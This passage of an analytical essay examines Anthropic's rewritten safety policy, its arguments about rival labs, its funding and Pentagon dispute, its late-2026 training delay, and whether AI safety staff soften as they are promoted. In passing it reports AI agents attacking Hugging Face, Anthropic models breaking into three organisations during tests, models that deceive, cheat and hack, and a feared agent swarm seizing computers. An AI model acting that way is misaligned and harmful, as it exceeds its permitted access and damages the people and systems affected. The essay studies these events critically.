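He argued that the old rules gave staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a danger threshold, because if it had, Anthropic would have to take very expensive measures or stop. It is easier to write an honest account of the risk when the account has no automatic consequence. This is a real problem, and NASA's engineers might have recognised it. But the policy had force because the consequence was automatic.

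Anthropic's leaders expected that within two years they might have models that the next level of the old policy would require them to protect from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do that alone, because he expected a lone pause in the politics of 2026 to make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire.

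His third reason was that the evidence had turned out less clear than he expected. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping with biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would find it hard to persuade others to pause too.

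Karnofsky denied that the rewrite broke a promise. He had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and he wished the original had not given so strong an impression that it bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had been consistent about this, but the critics complain mainly about his colleagues. People who heard that the policy might change expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards. thezvi agrees with those who find it misleading to present removing the pause as a natural revision. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, and had not claimed that they would never move.

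There is little sign that working at Anthropic changed Karnofsky's aims. He still wants governments to require more than companies will do voluntarily, and says he is disappointed by how little interest governments have shown. He was also arguing for the change a month after he joined, which left little time for a slow role effect like the one among Lieberman's foremen. But a role could have affected his judgement of the facts, making him more pessimistic about what one company pausing alone would achieve without making him care less about the danger. The advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment leaned towards their clients within about an hour, and Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, had been advising the company for months.

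The constraint explanation fits him well, because he said in advance that a company with careless rivals might need a way out, and he then worked for a company that did need one. He can also claim to have learned from the evidence, since researchers at GovAI, who did not work for Anthropic, saw the same evidence and came to accept much of his reasoning. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026.

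But others had predicted what Karnofsky says he learned. thezvi recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, never believed the policy would hold. The lesson about politics can also support the opposite conclusion, because if governments won't restrain AI companies, one company's restraint is less likely to spread but is one of the few kinds left.

Karnofsky changed how Anthropic chooses its goals. The old policy started from what would keep the risk low. For the Roadmap, his team asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was achievable. This probably gets more done, since staff tend to ignore targets they think are impossible. It also means the company no longer has to stop when it can't manage what would be safe. This is accommodation, because Anthropic now sets its goals to fit its constraints, though it may still have been the right choice.

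Karnofsky says he has a private document describing circumstances in which Anthropic should pause even if nobody else does, and that he may publish a version of it. Outsiders could learn more from that document than from any of his arguments if he published it before those circumstances arose.

### When is it right to keep up with a careless rival?

The case for version 3.0 depends on the claim that if Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would take the lead. A simple calculation shows when this is a good reason to continue. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent if a careful company is the first to build very powerful AI, and 10 per cent if a careless one is. If the careful company competes, it has an even chance of being first, but if it stops, the careless one certainly will be.

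risk if it competes = ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8 per cent

risk if it stops = 10 per cent

On these numbers it should compete. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Situation | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if the rival is first | Risk if the careful company competes | Risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Competing makes both companies hurry | 9 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
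| The careful company cuts safeguards to keep up | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| The rival cuts safeguards, and the careful company follows | 13 | 14 | 13.5 | 14 |

In the second row, the careful company should stop, because its presence makes the race faster and more dangerous for both. The last two rows show how the argument can justify almost any step. The company always compares itself with its rival, so continuing looks right as long as the company is slightly safer, even though the risk has risen from 8 to 13.5 per cent by the last row. The calculation also treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, although the rival may have cut its safeguards because the careful company was catching up.

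The argument is therefore sound only if the rival is close behind, the careful company really behaves differently, and its presence does little to speed up the race. The first condition seems to hold, since WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The third is more doubtful, because he accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

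Anthropic's own history also suggests that it can delay a release by a few months and remain competitive. It gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT in 2022 and was at the frontier less than two years later. In 2026 it held Mythos back for months and remained one of the leaders. Neither delay shows what would happen in a pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

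Anyone who sincerely believes the rival argument should also want laws that bind the rival. GovAI made this point against Anthropic soon after the rewrite, and thought the company was doing less than its own argument required. Until June, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing. That month Amodei called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block the release of dangerous models. This counts in his favour, since someone who wanted only an excuse to continue would have no reason to ask for such measures.

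### Gulf money and the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic has also applied the argument about rivals to fundraising. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia buy them. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But the Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest, he wrote, and without that money it would be much harder to stay at the frontier. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and an Abu Dhabi fund did so in February 2026.

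Amodei wrote this message for colleagues, so it is better evidence of what he thought than a press release would be. He seems to have kept his view but changed his conduct. If he did so because Anthropic depended on investors, the company should become more selective as it needs them less. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI, so its response to the next Gulf investor will help show whether this is happening. However, its need for chips has also grown, and a company that always needs more money will always depend on investors.

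Anthropic did, however, hold to its limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon. Its contract with the US Department of Defense ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused in the last week of February 2026, within days of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

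Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law, while that case continued. After these early rulings, Anthropic was partly protected but could still suffer losses.

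Anthropic refused under direct pressure from the government, even though refusing hurt its business. This is the clearest evidence against the view that the company gives way whenever business requires it. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, gives it credit for this and trusts a stand taken now more than a promise about the future. But the two February decisions differed in what they required of Anthropic. It could refuse to allow the particular Pentagon uses its leaders opposed and still build models, while a pause would have required it to stop. The founders seem more willing to lose a customer than to fall behind other AI developers.

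### A trust that can choose the board

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect their aims from investors. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. According to GovAI, version 3.0 requires both the trust and the board to approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's reasons for going ahead with a model depend partly on what its rivals are doing.

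The trust's founding rules allow a large enough majority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Its power over directors would also have little effect if the staff sided with the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI. There is no public sign that the trustees have ever blocked a decision or opposed the rewrite of the RSP. They may have agreed with all of it, or objected privately. Until they openly refuse something, outsiders can't tell whether they act as a check on Anthropic.

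### Amodei comes round to slowing down

Amodei (January 2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that, when people were worried about AI in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Eight months later, he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the pace had risen sharply since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic had admitted in July that its own models had broken into three organisations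 during badly configured tests, and in August it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the alignment of models from that period was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly.

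This looks more like learning than most reversals in the history of AI companies. Amodei names the evidence, most of which came after January, and it meets his earlier objection that the evidence was missing. He also moved towards caution as Anthropic grew richer and prepared to sell shares to the public, when Michels would have expected him to move away from it.

Self-interest could produce some of the same behaviour. Limiting how fast the whole industry can develop AI tends to preserve companies' relative positions, and by the autumn Anthropic was near the top. Even in 2025, Big Technology reported that some people in Silicon Valley thought Amodei wanted to slow AI down to shut out competitors. But he has also asked for things that an established company would normally resist. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with him that states should remain free to pass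 stricter safety laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new rules.

Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. thezvi welcomed the promise but reported that the companies have not given evaluators the full access it implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

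Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals. Someone who kept building AI only because of competition would support a pause that everyone joined, as Hassabis says he would. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would too, and suspects he wouldn't. If thezvi is right, Anthropic continues partly because its chief executive wants it to, and removing the competition would not be enough to make it stop.

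Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. But he hasn't said what evidence would convince him, and the people who would have to reach that conclusion own shares that would lose value if they did. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, two Anthropic researchers who resigned publicly in 2026, may have had less to lose.

### The delay announced after the listing

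On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the safety work is not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

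Reports disagree about whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, said that it was holding back only some newer models until it improves the filters that stop misuse. The narrower account fits better with Anthropic's recent release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

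Six weeks is a real cost if the nearest competitor is three months behind, since it gives up almost half of the lead. It is small next to the speed at which Anthropic is now moving. The evaluators at METR, who had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help was a large part of the reason. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice last year's speed would still cover about 1.8 times as much ground over the year:

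2 × (52 − 6) / 52 ≈ 1.8

METR's estimate also comes close to the AI research threshold in version 3.0 of the RSP, which is two years of progress at the earlier pace in a single year. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, and only on certain tasks. If Anthropic does cross it, the RSP requires the company only to pursue its own Roadmap goals, so the delay is a commitment its leaders chose to add.

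They also chose to limit the use of new models to build their successors. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, and can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. The difference between 14 days and 60 gives a rough idea of how much restraint Amodei thinks the company can exercise alone. If he means what he says about rivals, Anthropic should wait longer once others agree to do the same. OpenAI may soon join it. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had taken a step similar to the training delay with its next flagship model.

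The delay was probably real, not a performance for new shareholders. Tech Trenches found it listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, and a company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic's leaders had therefore chosen the delay before the shares began trading, though they may still have timed the essay to make the most of it. The blog also points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough.

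Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. They would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy its shares.

After the February rewrite, thezvi promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a serious cost. A six-week pause before one stage of training hardly qualifies. January will be a better test. The RSP won't require Anthropic's leaders to wait, and they will have to decide whether the safety work is finished when a competitor may be weeks from passing them and public shareholders are expecting the next model.

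## Do safety staff change as they rise in AI companies?

Amodei and Karnofsky have written enough in public for outsiders to compare their views over time. Most safety staff publish research but say little about why they approved or objected to a release. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring their views before and after a promotion, as Lieberman did with factory workers.

There is plenty of research on people who do similar work, but most of it relies on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review calls for more research that follows people over time. Interviewers can ask managers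 what they believed five years ago, but people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed, as Justice Blackmun was.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers from outside the industry would have to survey safety staff when they joined a company and every year afterwards, including after they left. A university could hold the names so that employers never saw who had said what. The researchers would then match each person who won a promotion with a colleague who had similar views and experience but stayed in the same job, and compare how far each had moved:

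effect of promotion = (promoted staff after − before) − (matched staff after − before)

Suppose the promoted staff's concern fell from 7.5 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale, while their matched colleagues' concern fell from 7.5 to 7.3. The effect of promotion would be −1.0 − (−0.2) = −0.8 points.

The study would need more people than one company could supply. If individual changes over two years had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers who wanted a four in five chance of detecting a true effect of one point would need about 36 people in each group:

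2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 1² ≈ 35.3

Detecting an effect of half a point would take about 140 people in each group. Few companies promote that many safety staff in two years, so several competing companies would have to cooperate.

The survey should have separate questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how much more dangerous a rival would be, and what the person would do about a given test result, because someone's answer to the first could stay the same while the other two changed. To get results without waiting two years, researchers could also show everyone the same invented safety report, telling half that it came from their own company and half that it came from a competitor. If senior staff were more lenient towards their own company than junior staff were, that would suggest their position had affected their judgement.

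Reorganisations offer another way to study this question. When a company closes a safety team and moves its members to other research groups, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, the staff do not choose the move. Comparing them with colleagues who stayed in safety teams would reduce the bias that arises because ambitious people seek promotion. Murdoch and colleagues used the restructuring of the European Commission in a similar way.

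### What ethics staff told researchers

The closest evidence comes from people who worked on ethics in large technology firms, mostly before chatbots became a big business. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, nearly all team leaders or principals, for *Owning Ethics*. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven of them did ethics work in their own time. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, including four machine learning staff who had no ethics role and could describe how others saw the ethics staff.

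The ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues mostly found their coworkers friendly but short of time. Product managers controlled the schedule, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after training a model, when a serious objection could mean missing the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would stand up for an ethics team that got in the way of a product. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing users down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

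Companies also reorganised their teams so often that staff lost the allies they had made. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Rakova and colleagues found that most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from terrible publicity. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others appealed to money. One person told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, told Ali's team that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make "a better product".

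Kate's approach works as long as the ethical choice also improves the product. Several of the people Ali interviewed described a feature for which the right choice was not to use AI, and nobody can recommend that as a way to improve the AI. Carol Cohn had the same difficulty when she learned the language of nuclear strategists. But Kate described her choice of words as a tactic, which suggests that her aims had not changed along with her vocabulary.

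One of Metcalf's informants said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics passes from engineering managers who act "for the right reasons" to boards, executives and lawyers who worry about liability. The reasons for a safeguard can therefore change from one level to the next without any individual changing. Ali and colleagues found that promotions depended on meeting launch dates and business targets. This selects against employees who hold up a launch to investigate a problem, making them less likely to become the managers who decide about the next one.

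More recent interviews suggest that people outside ethics teams think in business terms from the start. In *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many practitioners answered ethical questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by citing the law, company policy or business practice. One product manager said customers were often closer to the decision than the company was.

None of this research can show change over time, and the people who agreed to talk may be unusual. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Some of those whom Rakova's team interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020.

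Frontier AI companies also differ from these firms because their leaders say they believe in the danger. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company said that self-improving AI systems were regularly discussed internally. One was impressed that leaders raised the worry on their own. A safety researcher in such a company has less need to disguise her concern as a concern about product quality.

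Competition, however, looks much the same in both settings. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company playing by rules that "don't even exist" puts itself at a disadvantage. Seven years later, Anthropic made a similar argument for rewriting its policy. One of the ethics specialists they interviewed described her goal as an ethics race to the top, the phrase Amodei later used for Anthropic's plan.

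### Why five people left

People who resign can speak more freely than those who stay, though they are a self-selected group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team with Sutskever, left the next month. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced their departures in the same week, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*.

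Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), so he was not safety staff.

| Who left | What they said about people | What they said about incentives |
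|---|---|---|
| Leike | He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for a long time | Products came before safety, and his team struggled to get computing power |
| Kokotajlo | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | The company was racing to build AGI first |
| Sharma | He had seen in himself how hard it is to act on one's values | Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most |
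| Hitzig | OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer | Advertising could lead the company to abandon its principles to keep users engaged |
| Coxon | Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, but many at OpenAI did not | Each company races because it expects its rivals to be less careful |

Only Sharma, who managed safety staff, described a difficulty of his own. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as having seen it "within myself, within the organization", and in society too. This is the closest any of the five came to admitting that they had adapted to their institution, but he didn't say what he had set aside. He also wrote that he was proud of his work, had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic, and now wanted to study poetry. The Decoder took his letter to suggest that Anthropic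 had drifted from its founding principles, which is a stronger claim than he made.

Hitzig described a change in her employer, or in her opinion of it. In 2024 Altman had called advertising a "last resort", but by early 2026 OpenAI was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig worried that the company could use what people tell a chatbot about their health or relationships to manipulate them. She had joined believing she could help the company get ahead of such problems, and she called her change of mind a "slow realization". Her case shows that people who work inside a company can become more critical of it, as well as more sympathetic to it.

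Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. He thought the others had given up individually, not as an organised protest. If he was right, losing nearly half the group could produce a large selection effect. But he was estimating from outside the company and didn't publish the names, so nobody can check who counted as safety staff or whether the most worried were the ones who left.

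Coxon's evidence about incentives is mostly a forecast. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said, more revealingly, that staff sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. If he is right, employees could remain as frightened of AI as when they joined and still approve every release, because their view of the competition had changed. The advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment made a similar mistake.

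In four months at Anthropic, Coxon had little time to observe such a change in anyone. His earlier years at OpenAI may have shaped his opinion. He chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly replied to Coxon. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as writing "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who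 leads one of its oversight research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If promotion made people complacent, the most senior staff should be the calmest. Marks reported the opposite, and Coxon, who had no further reason to protect the company, partly agreed with him. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the role effect, in which managers stop believing in the danger.

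Marks's comparison doesn't rule out a smaller change, because he was comparing different people at one moment. If those who joined in 2021 rated their concern at 9 out of 10 and have since fallen to 7, while this year's recruits arrive at 5, the senior staff would still be more concerned than the junior staff, even though they had all become less concerned. Anthropic's early employees had left OpenAI or turned down other jobs partly because of safety, so they probably did start out more worried than people who joined a famous company about to sell its shares. Hooghe's comparison of European officials with different lengths of service has the same weakness. Marks was also giving his impression, not survey results.

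Hubinger and Marks wrote that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future product, an admission unlikely to raise its share price. That is a reason to doubt that these senior staff were exaggerating to attract investors, even though Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time. Some participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that frontier companies have reason to overstate what their systems can do because they answer to investors.

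Hubinger's figure is not extreme either. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey's questions had no ten-year limit, so the figures are not quite comparable, but he has clearly not persuaded himself that AI is safe.

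The replies give much less evidence about conduct. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers are racing them, and he said many staff "desperately want to slow down". This fits the theory of structural constraint, which predicts that people will do what their situation demands even when they hold a different view. Hubinger and Marks may also have accepted a part in a dangerous project in return for a chance to make it safer. In either case, a safety manager could stay worried for her whole career and approve the same releases as someone who had never worried.

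More than 1,300 people at frontier companies had already asked for help with this constraint in July 2026, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan. Their request fits Marks's account, because tools that slow the whole industry would let people act on their concern without handing the lead to a rival. The letter came before Amodei's September essay with nearly the same title, so at least in public, some staff acted before the chief executive.

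Staff risk little by signing such a letter compared with refusing to approve a model. Unlike the OpenAI staff who wanted Altman back in 2023, the signatories did not threaten to leave. A count of senior names also doesn't show that senior staff are more concerned than junior staff. That would require comparing the share of each group that signed. If 20 per cent of managers and 10 per cent of other researchers had signed, Marks's claim would look stronger, although managers may also have less to fear from signing.

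### Shares and silence

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest, and that he left two months before then. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised at least as harshly.

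Few people are in a position to give up so little. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If this is her only grant, she loses less by leaving each year, and after four years she loses nothing. But if the company makes her a similar grant every year, then from the fourth grant onwards she always has $5 million at stake just after a new one arrives:

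2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5

Resigning is always expensive, just as Thomson's officials always had another decision ahead for which to save their influence. If promotion brings larger share grants, it makes the problem worse, because the people with the most say over a release then have the most to lose from a quarrel about it. Even vested shares give their owners a reason to care about the price, so an employee who no longer depends on the salary may still depend financially on the company.

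OpenAI once went further, asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warning that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. They were also not supposed to mention the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to disparage the company, and said it would not enforce that promise against people who raised safety concerns.

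These terms make it harder to tell who changed. An OpenAI researcher who left quietly in 2022 may have been content, or may have signed away the right to criticize the company. Public resignations became more common after the terms came to light, which could mean that more people were unhappy or only that more could speak.

The law protects some employees who speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Since January 2026, California has partly filled this gap by forbidding frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for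 such reports.

The protection is narrow. It probably would not have covered Coxon, who worked on pre-training and posted his warning on social media, or a safety researcher whose worry was not tied to a specific danger. One person Ali's team interviewed, who had started his company's AI ethics work, quit because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Someone in his position today would have a legal channel in California but would still have to tell more senior colleagues to cancel their product.

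### Should worried people take these jobs?

One argument against safety-minded people working at AI companies is that the companies would do the same work anyway. They need models that follow instructions, refuse to help criminals and stay out of other firms' computers, because customers won't buy models that don't. If people who fear extinction do this work, the company saves the money it would have paid someone else. Their results can also speed up the AI race. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made chatbots good enough to sell.

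Opponents of taking these jobs doubt that newcomers will gain much influence. A junior researcher has no say over a release, and someone who earns a say has usually spent years choosing which objections to raise. At every stage she faces the effectiveness trap, the temptation to stay quiet now to keep her influence for later. Her presence may also reassure politicians and new recruits that responsible people are in charge.

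Some critics add that minor safety work prevents the accidents that would otherwise alert governments. The attack on Hugging Face did more to slow OpenAI than years of argument. But acting on this reasoning would mean leaving faults unfixed in the hope that the resulting accidents will be useful and small, and nobody can promise that they will be small.

Defenders reply that the companies will fill the posts even if safety-minded people refuse them. If everyone who takes extinction seriously stays away, people who don't will judge whether a test result is alarming. Researchers inside a company can also study its most capable models months before anyone else, and their work has sometimes made a difference, as it did to the timing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Astra. Without safety staff, there might have been no warning to act on in either case. Insiders can also tell the public what they have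 seen, which Coxon could not have done from a university.

An employee who worries about safety adds most in work that is hard to check, provided her employer lets her report what she finds. A company can easily check whether a filter blocks a forbidden request, so an indifferent engineer may build it as well as a worried one. Judging whether a model is hiding something is harder to check, and an indifferent researcher might accept the first reassuring answer. The argument for joining as a potential whistleblower also depends on the employee speaking up. If she writes down before joining what would make her resign, and gives a copy to a friend outside the company, it is at least harder for her to relax those conditions without noticing.

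Marks and Coxon agree about the danger and why companies press on despite it. Marks wrote that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Coxon came to think that no safety effort inside a company could make the project responsible unless governments stepped in or the whole industry agreed to slow down, and he left AI altogether. Leike left OpenAI but joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same research.
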